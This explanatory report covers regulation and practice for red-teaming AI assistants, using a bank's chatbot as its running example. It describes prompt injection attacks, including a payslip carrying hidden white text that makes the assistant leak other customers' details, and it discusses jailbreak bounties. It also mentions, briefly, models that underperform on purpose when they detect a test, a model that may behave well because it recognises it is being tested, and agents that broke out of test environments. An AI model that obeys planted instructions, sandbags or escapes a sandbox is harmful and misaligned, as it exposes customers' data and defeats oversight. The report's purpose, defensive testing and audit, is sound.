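The appendix sets stricter requirements for testing effort. Developers must be as skilled at drawing out dangerous behaviour as the attackers in their own risk scenarios, and must test with the tools and surrounding software that they expect people to use. They must also try to prevent a model from hiding its abilities. The Code treats it as a form of deception when a model detects a test and deliberately does worse. Tests of protections must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or retraining the model to remove its refusals. A report based only on last year's prompts would therefore be hard to justify, because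 adaptive attackers have easily beaten defences that had resisted fixed lists of prompts.

Evaluators need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which they might show with a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, to its internal activity and to versions with the fewest protections. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum time for most evaluations. Under the Code, outside evaluators should generally take part alongside the developer's staff.

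### Who is responsible, and what they keep

Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities for systemic risk. A developer can satisfy it by arranging them as follows.

| Responsibility | Who can hold it | The bank's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A committee of the board, or an independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products | The executive who signs the launch |
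| Support and monitoring | A senior risk officer who does not run research or products | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance that the process works | A head of internal audit or similar person, with outside help as needed | Internal audit |

The bank is not subject to the Code, but most banks would recognise this arrangement from their own risk management. It stops the head of product from being the only senior person who judges whether the product is too risky. It does not specify where the red team belongs in the organisation. One sign of a healthy culture listed in the Code is that staff who assess risks have enough independence, so a red team that reports to the head of product would need some other protection from pressure.

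Under Measure 10.1, the developer keeps detailed descriptions of its evaluations, results and protections for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also be able to show the AI Office how it made its main decisions, although it doesn't have to store everything in one place. The measure doesn't require every transcript, but a developer should keep them all, since the AI Office may request further random samples and can't judge a disputed score from a summary.

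By searching old records, a developer can also find failures that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic did with its past test runs. Under the Code, a developer must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

### California and New York

US states have focused on making frontier developers disclose their practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries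 of their assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 doesn't directly require anyone to run adversarial tests. But if a company's framework promises them, skipping them could break the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a company that advertised a success rate it knew was meaningless.

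A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bank's three findings are far below that level. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's law more closely. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states will publish, or make companies publish, information that stays mostly confidential in the EU's Model Reports, but they require much less detail about how the tests worked than the EU does.

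### What the bank itself must prove

Older laws matter more to the bank than any of these. DORA requires financial firms to run a testing programme for their computer systems, and to test at least once a year those that support critical or important functions. Its examples of suitable tests include vulnerability scans, source code reviews, end-to-end tests and penetration tests. Testers can be employees or outsiders, but they must be independent. Firms also need procedures for ranking the problems they find, fixing them and checking the repairs.

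DORA doesn't mention language models or jailbreaks. The bank has to decide whether its assistant supports a critical or important function, which depends mainly on how much a failure would harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. An assistant that only explains product terms might not support such a function, but one that reads from the main account system is harder to exclude. A yearly penetration test of that system would be incomplete if nobody tried to reach it through the chat window.

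Supervisors also select some larger firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. Firms normally undergo these tests every three years. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must give the bank the right to inspect and audit it and must require it to cooperate in the tests. That gives the bank more leverage than ETSI's recommendation that developers share their findings, though it doesn't guarantee access to everything the supplier's red team found.

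The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not the assistant is critical. It requires organisations to protect personal data with suitable measures and, where appropriate, to test regularly whether those measures work. If a real customer obtained a neighbour's balance, the bank would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority could then ask what the bank had tested before launch.

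An auditor would want more than a success rate. For the branch-manager finding, they would want to start from the rule that customers may see only their own data and follow the records. Those records should cover the test, the version of the assistant, the 6 successes in 200 attempts, the change to the account tool, the retest and, finally, the name of the person who approved the launch. The auditor might then pick other findings at random and try to trace them the same way. If the bank can produce this trail for one impressive case but not for ten ordinary ones, its testing programme probably doesn't work as described.

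### Standards for auditors

Auditors have few criteria for judging red teaming. ISO/IEC 42119-7, the planned international standard on red teaming, is still in development, so auditors cannot yet assess a bank against a final text. The ISO/IEC specification on software testing for AI is available and can help the bank organise its tests, but following it does not certify that the assistant resists attack.

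ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a certifiable standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and process of improvement. A certificate shows that an auditor found that this system met the standard. A bank could hold a certificate even if its AI assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 9 of 100 invoices, provided the bank had a working process for finding and handling such failures. Buyers should therefore not treat the certificate as a security test result.

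The lack of harmonised European standards is a legal problem, because a system that met them would be presumed to comply with the AI Act. Until they exist, the developer of a high-risk system has to argue that it meets the general requirements of Article 15, and the auditor has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

### Can a score show compliance?

COMPL-AI, a 2024 project by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, tried to make the Act measurable. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues started from six principles behind the Act, such as technical robustness, privacy and fairness. They turned each principle into technical requirements, matched these with existing benchmarks where they could, and ran the benchmarks on 12 language models. For resistance to cyberattack, for example, they tested whether a user could override a model's instructions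 or make it reveal them. They gave each model scores between 0 and 1.

Reuters reported in October 2024 that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged 0.75 or more, but one of Meta's models scored 0.42 on prompt hijacking and one of Mistral's scored 0.38. Those models are now obsolete, but their scores show why an average can't establish compliance. Strong results on toxic language do not make up for a weakness that lets strangers take over the system, and no provision of the Act allows a developer to offset one with the other.

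The mapping also has gaps. Guldimann and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for some requirements, including the ability to explain a model's output, and had only rough measures for others, such as privacy and copyright. Much of the Act concerns things that no benchmark can measure, such as whether a bank's staff can overrule a loan decision, whether someone signed the test report, or whether the developer monitors the system after release. COMPL-AI tests models, whereas Article 15 applies to whole systems, including their filters and tools.

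The Act sets no passing score, even where a benchmark fits. A level of robustness that is "appropriate" for an assistant that recommends films would be too low for one that screens loan applicants. The score is evidence about one part of the judgement of whether a system is robust enough, and the developer still has to relate it to the system's use and the harm a failure would cause. COMPL-AI is most useful for finding weak areas and comparing models under identical conditions.

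Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* is a checklist that turns that article of the EU AI Act into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer has documented the system's error rates and completed reports on tests under difficult conditions. A developer could answer yes to both even if the system performed badly in the tests. The checklist helps an auditor find missing records, but somebody still has to read the reports and judge the results.

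### The "security theater" objection

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues warned of "security theater", a show of safety that does little to provide it. They complained mainly about vagueness. A company could announce that experts had attacked its model without disclosing what they looked for, how long they had, what they found or whether anyone fixed it. Feffer and colleagues proposed questions to settle before, during and after each exercise, covering the threat being tested, the team's make-up and resources, how it would report results and what would happen next.

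The Code now requires the largest developers to answer most of these questions. The Model Report must describe the risks, the test methods, the evaluators' access and resources, the results and the reasons for release. The developer must also act on the results, because it has promised not to proceed while the risks are unacceptable. The Commission can run its own tests on the model, which makes superficial testing riskier for the developer than it was in 2024.

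But the answers go mostly to the AI Office. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their protections. There is good reason for this, since a full report could teach attackers which jailbreaks work. As a result, though, the bank, its customers and independent researchers may have little more to go on than Feffer and colleagues did. California's public summaries help somewhat, but a developer can write one without revealing how many attempts its testers made or how often the scorer was wrong.

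The system therefore relies on the AI Office having enough skilled people to read and challenge the reports. In 2025, the experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute site, they also worried that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. If the office only checks that every section of a report is present, developers could meet their reporting duties with the kind of performance that Feffer and colleagues described.

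The Code does not cover smaller developers and deployers. A bank can tell its customers that it has "red-teamed" its assistant without saying anything more. Its supervisor can demand the records under DORA, but the law doesn't require those records to include any prompt injection tests unless the bank or the supervisor decides that the risk calls for them.

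## When should outsiders do the testing?

The bank's security team knows the assistant well but works for the people who want to launch it. An outside tester has no launch date to meet and may try attacks the team never considered. However, an outsider has to learn the system first and needs permission to see most of it.

### Insiders and outsiders compared

In-house testers have better access and can work faster. A developer's staff can attack unfinished models, and a bank's engineers can run regression tests after every edit, which would be slow and expensive to contract out. But outsiders are at a disadvantage partly because companies choose to give them so little access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute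 each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Insiders also know the system, but people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they designed it to stop. That may be one reason Nasr and colleagues broke so many published defences, although their ample computing power also helped.

Companies also worry about secrecy, because an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to get past them and could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and recommend temporary accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements. The 2026 escapes are mixed evidence on whether in-house testing is safer. Anthropic traced its three incidents to tests involving an outside company's environment, but OpenAI's agents broke out of OpenAI's own tests.

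Supporters of outside testing say that outsiders have no stake in the release, though a contractor who hopes for more work from the same client has some. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many important failures that independent researchers found in released models. For example, safeguards failed in less common languages, and customers could remove them by retraining a model through the company's own service. The list doesn't show how many of these failures the companies already knew about.

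The bank can keep routine tests in-house. It should bring in outsiders before the first launch, before the assistant can do something new such as make payments, and whenever someone else has to rely on the result. An outside tester adds little credibility if the bank chose all the tests and can suppress the results.

### Four kinds of outsider

Individual agreements vary, but the usual arrangements differ as follows.

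| Outsider | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted or invited testers | Whatever the agreement allows | Usually the company | Often the company, through the contract | How one version performed on the agreed tests |
| Government institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | Whether tests found a serious risk, and how developers compare |
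| Bug bounty hunters | The public product, or a private contest | The company, for successful attacks | The company, through the bounty's rules | That a particular attack works |
| Uninvited researchers | The public product | Themselves or their employers | The researchers, at some legal risk | That a particular attack works |

A company can control a contractor's work closely. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network, commissions each exercise and decides who takes part, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Apollo's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it can be to draw conclusions from a short engagement. The model seldom deceived anyone in the tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being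 tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on fees from developers, but it has no regulations to enforce, so it relies on their cooperation. It had no more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Apollo did. Government testing still seems to add to what other testers find. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said government researchers had found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques in their models. The report gives no numbers, but companies have little reason to exaggerate their own products' failures.

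A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems, including hidden instructions that make an agent leak a user's data. To qualify, such an attack must work at least 50% of the time. The invoice attack on the bank's assistant was serious enough to keep file uploads switched off, but it would not have qualified because it first worked in only 9 of 100 attempts. The high threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it gives researchers no reason to report rarer leaks that a persistent attacker could exploit.

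That bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private contests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first vetted entrant whose single prompt got the model to answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. A confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, reply and finding. The contest could help OpenAI repair its model, but outsiders could learn little from it, because an unclaimed prize might mean that the model was robust or that few people had tried.

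Researchers who test models uninvited can publish what they like, but a company doesn't have to respond. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, one researcher found seven jailbreaks that drew dangerous information out of language models, such as instructions for making methamphetamine. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Days before the company's stock market debut in November 2026, the researcher tried one again, and the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not reply to further reports.

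This is one side's account. If it is accurate, either the repair never worked or a later change undid it. Anthropic could have caught either problem by saving the prompts as a regression test.

Publicity may speed up repairs, but the evidence is ambiguous. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the company Alt Security found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Alt Security said that all five flaws it had made public now had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately did not. However, researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so the fixes may have led to the publicity.

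### What each level of access can show

The claims a tester can support depend on what the company lets them see.

| Access | What it adds | Claim it can support | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Nothing that a customer lacks | This attack works on the finished product | Whether the model is harmless or a filter is hiding the danger |
| Unfiltered model | Versions without filters or training to refuse | What the model can do if its protections fail | Whether a more skilled attacker could get more out of it |
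| Internal documents | Training data, instructions, past results and known weaknesses | Whether public claims match the company's own evidence | Whether the documents are complete |
| Weights | Internal activity, computed attacks and retraining | The best available estimate of hidden abilities | How a product built on the model behaves |

Suppose a tester asks the supplier's model for help with a cyberattack and it refuses. Through the public interface, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or is withholding it. If a version without safety training gives good instructions, the model has the skill and the public depends on its protections. If that version also fails, the model may be less dangerous, though the tester might have asked badly.

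Charnock and colleagues call both of these arrangements black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access shows part of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. White-box access shows all of the model's internal activity and lets the tester retrain the model in any way.

Even partial access can save testers a lot of work. If a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a forbidden tool call, a tester using the public interface would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the call depends on the first token of the model's reply, a tester who can read the token probabilities could find the risk with one request. Those probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design, so companies are reluctant to share them.

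Internal documents help a tester judge whether a company has reported its results fairly. If a company published only tests run with the filters on, a tester with the full records would see the omission. Companies sometimes offer an assurance instead of the documents. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed to METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A reader who doubts OpenAI's tests has no more reason to trust that assurance.

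Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting had missed. Their paper classifies kinds of access but does not measure how many more failures each reveals. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, and white-box access with comprehensive information for large jumps in capability or when a release depends on the results.

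To find out whether the account tool checks who is logged in, the bank's outside testers need the whole assistant, its tool logs and a description of its filter, but not the model's weights. If they report only that they "could not break the model", the bank still won't know whether the tool makes that check.

The length of the testing period matters as much as access. With three weeks or less, outside evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong, so they mainly find obvious weaknesses. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a version the evaluators never tested.

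### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, requires developers, with two exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to testing by their own staff.

A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. This exemption saves repeated work on small updates, but benchmarks could miss a change that an outsider would have found.

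The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. The developer can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Besides expertise, outside evaluators need adequate information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the test questions and spoil the test for the next version.

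When the developer attaches outside reports to its Model Report under Measure 7.4, it must explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must show which exception applied. Attaching a report does not mean the developer endorses it, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

The duty to attach reports is subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so a strict contract could keep a critical report from the AI Office. The developer would still have to disclose the relevant results under Measure 7.3, but the Office would receive the developer's account of the criticism instead of the report itself.

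### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Proving that a jailbreak works usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company can close the researcher's account, and in the United States it might sue under laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

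Their evidence comes from their own experience and informal talks with colleagues. It shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, and it leaves out people who were too worried to start.

Researchers have proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows published rules, such as avoiding other people's data and reporting flaws promptly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and would provide a transparent process for appealing mistaken penalties. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers and give them access that the company can trace, so that the company would not choose who tests its systems.

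One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were, so anyone who misused the results would lose it. This rule works better for lawsuits, which come after the event, than for account suspensions, because a company that sees a stream of dangerous requests has to decide immediately whether to suspend the account. The promises also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

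In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Anthropic and Meta offered protection for traditional security research but kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for a safe harbour to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not people who study AI safety.

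Two later measures adopt parts of the idea. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise to take no legal action against researchers, to waive some restrictive terms and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. It covers only systems that the customer owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, a researcher could attack the bank's assistant without fear of legal action from the bank, but might still break the model supplier's terms.

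Europe's Code goes further for a smaller group. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest protections. Developers may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. The measure also concerns systemic risks, so it would not help someone investigating whether a bank's assistant leaks customers' balances.

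In 2022, the US Justice Department announced a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, such as work on unexpected behaviour that isn't a security flaw.

### Sharing reports of flaws

Protection for researchers is of limited use if their reports reach only one of the affected developers. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who were unsure whether to notify developers or publish their methods, and who sometimes told only close contacts. Since the same jailbreak can work on several models, a private report to one developer may leave the others exposed. The researcher with the seven jailbreaks worked with people from CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated reports of software flaws. Such a group can pass one report to every affected developer,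 but each developer still has to act on it.

Researchers and companies also need to agree on how long a flaw should stay secret. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period. Under the Code, a developer can normally delay an outside evaluator's publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. In disclosure terms quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

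Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that from 2027 Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws it finds in other organisations' software, because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. The same reasoning would support a short deadline for flaws in Anthropic's own models, although fixing a model can be harder than correcting a line of code.

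### OpenAI and promptfoo

An outside tester may still use a tool owned by the company whose model they are testing. On March 9, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes an open-source testing tool. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to add reports that help customers meet compliance requirements. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month.

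The worry is that OpenAI now has a commercial interest in the results. A bank could run OpenAI's model on OpenAI's platform, attack it with OpenAI's tool and give its auditor the tool's report. Even without falsifying anything, OpenAI could put less effort into attacks that expose flaws in its own models, or be slow to support rivals' models.

OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project, and Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said the project would continue to support many providers and models. Because the code is open, anyone can inspect it for special treatment of OpenAI's models, or make a separate version if the project changes direction. Sacra, an investment research firm, notes that the core evaluation functions run entirely on the user's computer.

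Open code is a good safeguard against hidden rules in the software, but it doesn't cover the whole testing process. By default, promptfoo requests attacks from a cloud service and uses an OpenAI model to grade replies. Nobody can tell from the public code how that model will judge a reply. Sacra adds that the free version limits the number of red-team probes. A separate version would also need people to keep its attacks up to date. Neither company's announcement describes any arrangement to keep the tool's development independent of OpenAI's model business.

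These are reasons to check the tool's results, but they don't show that OpenAI has biased them. Switching to garak or PyRIT would not remove the conflict of interest, because their owners, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also develop AI models. The bank can test for bias by taking replies from OpenAI's model and a competitor's, adding the same known failures to each set, and hiding which model wrote each reply. If the grader misses more failures in OpenAI's set, the bank should use a different grader.

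## Can one evaluation serve security, development and compliance?

The bank can attack its assistant once and share the results with its security, development and compliance groups, provided it records enough detail and doesn't use the results to draw conclusions about anything the attack didn't test. Each group will still need some tests of its own.

### One finding, three uses

The bank now wants to switch file uploads back on. The assistant's search function keeps all customers' uploaded files in one collection. In the test copy, a tester logs in as an invented customer and uploads a payslip with an instruction, planted in white text, to search for mortgage applications and add any names and addresses to the answer. The tester then asks for a summary of the payslip. In 6 of 50 runs, the assistant reveals another invented customer's details. The identity check in the account tool doesn't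 help, because the assistant never calls that tool.

Engineers change the search function so that it returns only the logged-in customer's files and the bank's own pages. The testers repeat the attack 50 times and see no failures.

| Result | What the bank can say with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 failures in 50 runs before the repair (12%) | The attack works between about 6% and 24% of the time |
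| 0 failures in 50 runs after the repair | It works less than about 6% of the time |
| 0 failures in 300 runs after the repair | It works less than about 1% of the time |

The security team needs a severity rating and a fix. At a 12% chance per upload, an account holder who uploads the payslip five times has about a 47% chance of seeing someone else's details, so the team rates the finding as high and keeps uploads off. It also insists on fixing the search function itself rather than adding a line to the system prompt.

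The engineers turn the payslip into two saved tests. The quick one runs after every edit and sends the model's forbidden search request straight to the search function, which must return nothing from other customers. The slow one uploads the payslip to the whole assistant many times before each release, and any confirmed leak blocks the release. The engineers also save a similar case in which a customer asks for her own old mortgage application.

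Compliance staff need a dated record that links the leak to the rule that customers may see only their own data. It must identify the version tested, the repair and the person who approved it. The customers in the test copy were invented and uploads were off on the live site, so the bank has no data breach to report. If uploads had been live, staff would have had to respond to the same six failures by searching the logs for real victims.

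The 50 clean runs are more useful to the engineers than to compliance staff. If the repair had made no difference, all six failures would have fallen in the first 50 of the 100 runs only about 1% of the time, so the engineers have good evidence that it helped. Compliance staff want to know whether the leak can still happen, and the result is compatible with one leak in every 20 uploads. Another 250 clean runs on the same version would lower the upper limit on the leak rate to about 1%, which a persistent attacker could still exploit. The direct test of the search function is much stronger evidence that the bank has closed this route. The full runs are more useful for finding other routes, such as file text left in the assistant's memory.

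NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an international standard on AI testing, calls these two questions verification (whether a system meets its specification) and validation (whether it meets the requirements of its intended use). The engineers can verify that the search function returns only permitted files. To validate the assistant, the bank also has to know how customers and criminals will use it.

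### The shared record

The security, development and compliance teams can all work from one record of each finding. The security team sees every field in full, while the other two see only what they need.

| Field | Entry for this finding | Engineers see | Compliance staff see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target version and settings | Assistant build, supplier's dated model name, system prompt, filter and search versions, temperature, date of the runs | Everything | Build, model name and date |
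| Requirement | Customers may see only their own data | The rule | The rule, with links to the policy and laws behind it |
| Threat model | An account holder who can upload files and keep trying | Everything | Everything |
| Input | The payslip, its hidden text and the customer's question | Everything except held-out variants | A description of the attack |
| Raw output | All replies, with search and tool logs | Everything | A sealed copy that an auditor can open |
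| Scorer and its error rate | A search for the invented names and addresses, which missed 2 of 100 known leaks and flagged none of 200 clean replies | Everything | The error rates in plain words |
| Number of runs | 6 failures in 50, with the margin of error | Everything | Everything |
| Severity | High, with the damage, success rate and possible number of attempts listed separately | Everything | The rating and the reason |
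| Owner | One engineer for the repair and one executive for the remaining risk | Everything | Everything |
| Repair | The search function returns only the customer's own files and the bank's pages | The code change and its review | What changed, when, and who approved it |
| Retest | 0 failures in 50, with 250 more runs due before release | Everything | Everything |
| Limits | One file type, English only, invented customers; expires when the model, search function or filter changes | Everything | Everything |

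The raw output lets the bank score the runs again if it later finds a fault in the scorer. For instance, the search for invented addresses would miss a reply that described a house without giving its number. The limits field stops a manager from reading "0 in 50" as proof that the problem is fixed. Every field should accept "unknown", because a blank could mean that nobody checked or that the question didn't apply.

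The bank can add a code from a public list of attacks to the threat model field, so staff can find similar cases later. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released on November 9 includes an index of attacks on AI agents for this kind of precise reference. The draft is open for comment until December 18, so the codes may change.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for benchmark results. The project's website displays the same record in two modes, so a correction appears in both. The research mode lists exactly which settings are missing, while the summary mode, for regulators and other non-technical readers, states that nobody documented how the model was prompted. Policy staff among the 12 people interviewed for the project said they had little time to piece together technical details. Early feedback was positive, but Reuel and colleagues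 have not yet tested systematically whether readers make better decisions with the cards.

Their data also shows that published results rarely contain enough detail to share. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average. These are public benchmark scores, and companies may keep better records internally. But a bank that relies on its supplier's published scores often won't be able to fill in the first field of its own record.

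But busy testers may not complete a long form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that they required between 4 and 20 fields. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. The researchers' own form requires six fields and offers up to 30, and earlier answers determine which questions appear. The bank could also require only the version, input, output and requirement when a tester first sees a leak. The security team would add the rest after confirming the leak.

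### Building the assessment from objectives

Even a complete record is of little use if the test didn't measure what the organisation needed to know. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft, AI 200-2, that starts with what an organisation wants to find out. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation runs its system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST published the draft on August 7 and took comments until October 6.

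In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) explains the method's four stages to compliance staff. The bank could apply them as follows.

Each group writes down the decision it has to make. Security must decide whether to turn on uploads, engineers must determine whether a change has reopened a leak, and compliance must judge whether the assistant meets the rule on customers' data. All three need to know how often data leaks. Only the engineers need an answer within minutes, and only compliance needs to show a third party how the bank reached its answer.

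**Define and construct.** The bank chooses what to measure and how. Its Blocks might be the leak rate, the share of legitimate requests the assistant answers, and the share of findings an auditor can trace from start to finish. One Event could be a week of open-ended attacks, another a repeated run of fixed cases, and a third an exercise in which an auditor picks ten old findings and follows their records. The Tools would include the scorer and a program that searches the logs. The run of fixed cases serves all three groups. The auditor's exercise is separate because attacking the assistant can't show whether the bank keeps good records.

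**Apply and measure.** The bank runs the Events and fills in the shared record. It can run a small set of cases after each change and the full assessment before a release, similar to the approach the EU's Code of Practice sets out for frontier developers.

**Synthesize and interrogate.** The three groups meet to decide which conclusions the results support. Marks suggests asking what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. In the payslip example, the untested cases include photographs of documents, languages other than English, and files that joint account holders share.

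The method suits a bank whose three groups want different things from the same tests, because the groups must state what they want before anyone runs an attack. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests that every system must pass. In Marks's experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

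But an organisation that sets its own objectives can set easy ones. If the bank's only objective were to confirm the repair, it could upload the payslip 50 times, complete all four stages and learn nothing about other files. Someone outside the product team should compare the objectives with the threat model and the bank's legal duties before the second stage begins.

Some objectives also need evidence that no attack can provide. Majumdar and colleagues recommend looking at second-order effects, such as changes in how people behave once they use a system. Customers might stop reading their mortgage offers because the assistant summarises them. The bank could learn this only by studying customers after release.

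### New attacks or repeatable ones

The security team wants attacks nobody has tried before, while engineers and auditors want the same attacks each time so they can tell whether a change in the result comes from the assistant or from the test. NIST's outline defines testing as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, which excludes most of what a red team does in its first week.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend pairing red teaming with structured testing. The bank can let its testers improvise and then save what they find as fixed test cases, as Zhou's framework also proposes. It should record the improvised attempts separately from the fixed-case results, because the attempts that led to finding an attack give a poor estimate of how often that attack succeeds.

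Suppose the testers write 40 documents that each work 12% of the time, and try each one five times. There is about a 44% chance that at least one document will work three or more times, an apparent success rate of at least 60%. If the bank selects that document and reports those five runs, it will greatly overstate the danger. It should select the document first and then measure the success rate, such as 6 in 50, in fresh runs.

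The bank needs two separate exercises if it wants to find new failures and also measure a failure rate it can compare over time. An open-ended search doesn't produce a comparable rate, because testers drop ideas that don't work and pursue those that show promise. The bank can still record how many people searched, for how long and with what access, so that an auditor can judge whether a search that found no failures is meaningful evidence.

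### What to keep secret

A payslip that gets a bank's model to reveal other customers' addresses is useful to both engineers and thieves. The security team will want to limit who sees it, but the supplier, the regulator and other banks that use the same model all have some claim to know about it.

The bank can avoid much of this conflict by reporting its testing method separately from the attack itself. It can disclose the type of attack, the number of runs, the scorer's error rate and the test's limits without including the hidden text. A regulator can use those details to judge the quality of the test, but they would be of little use to a thief.

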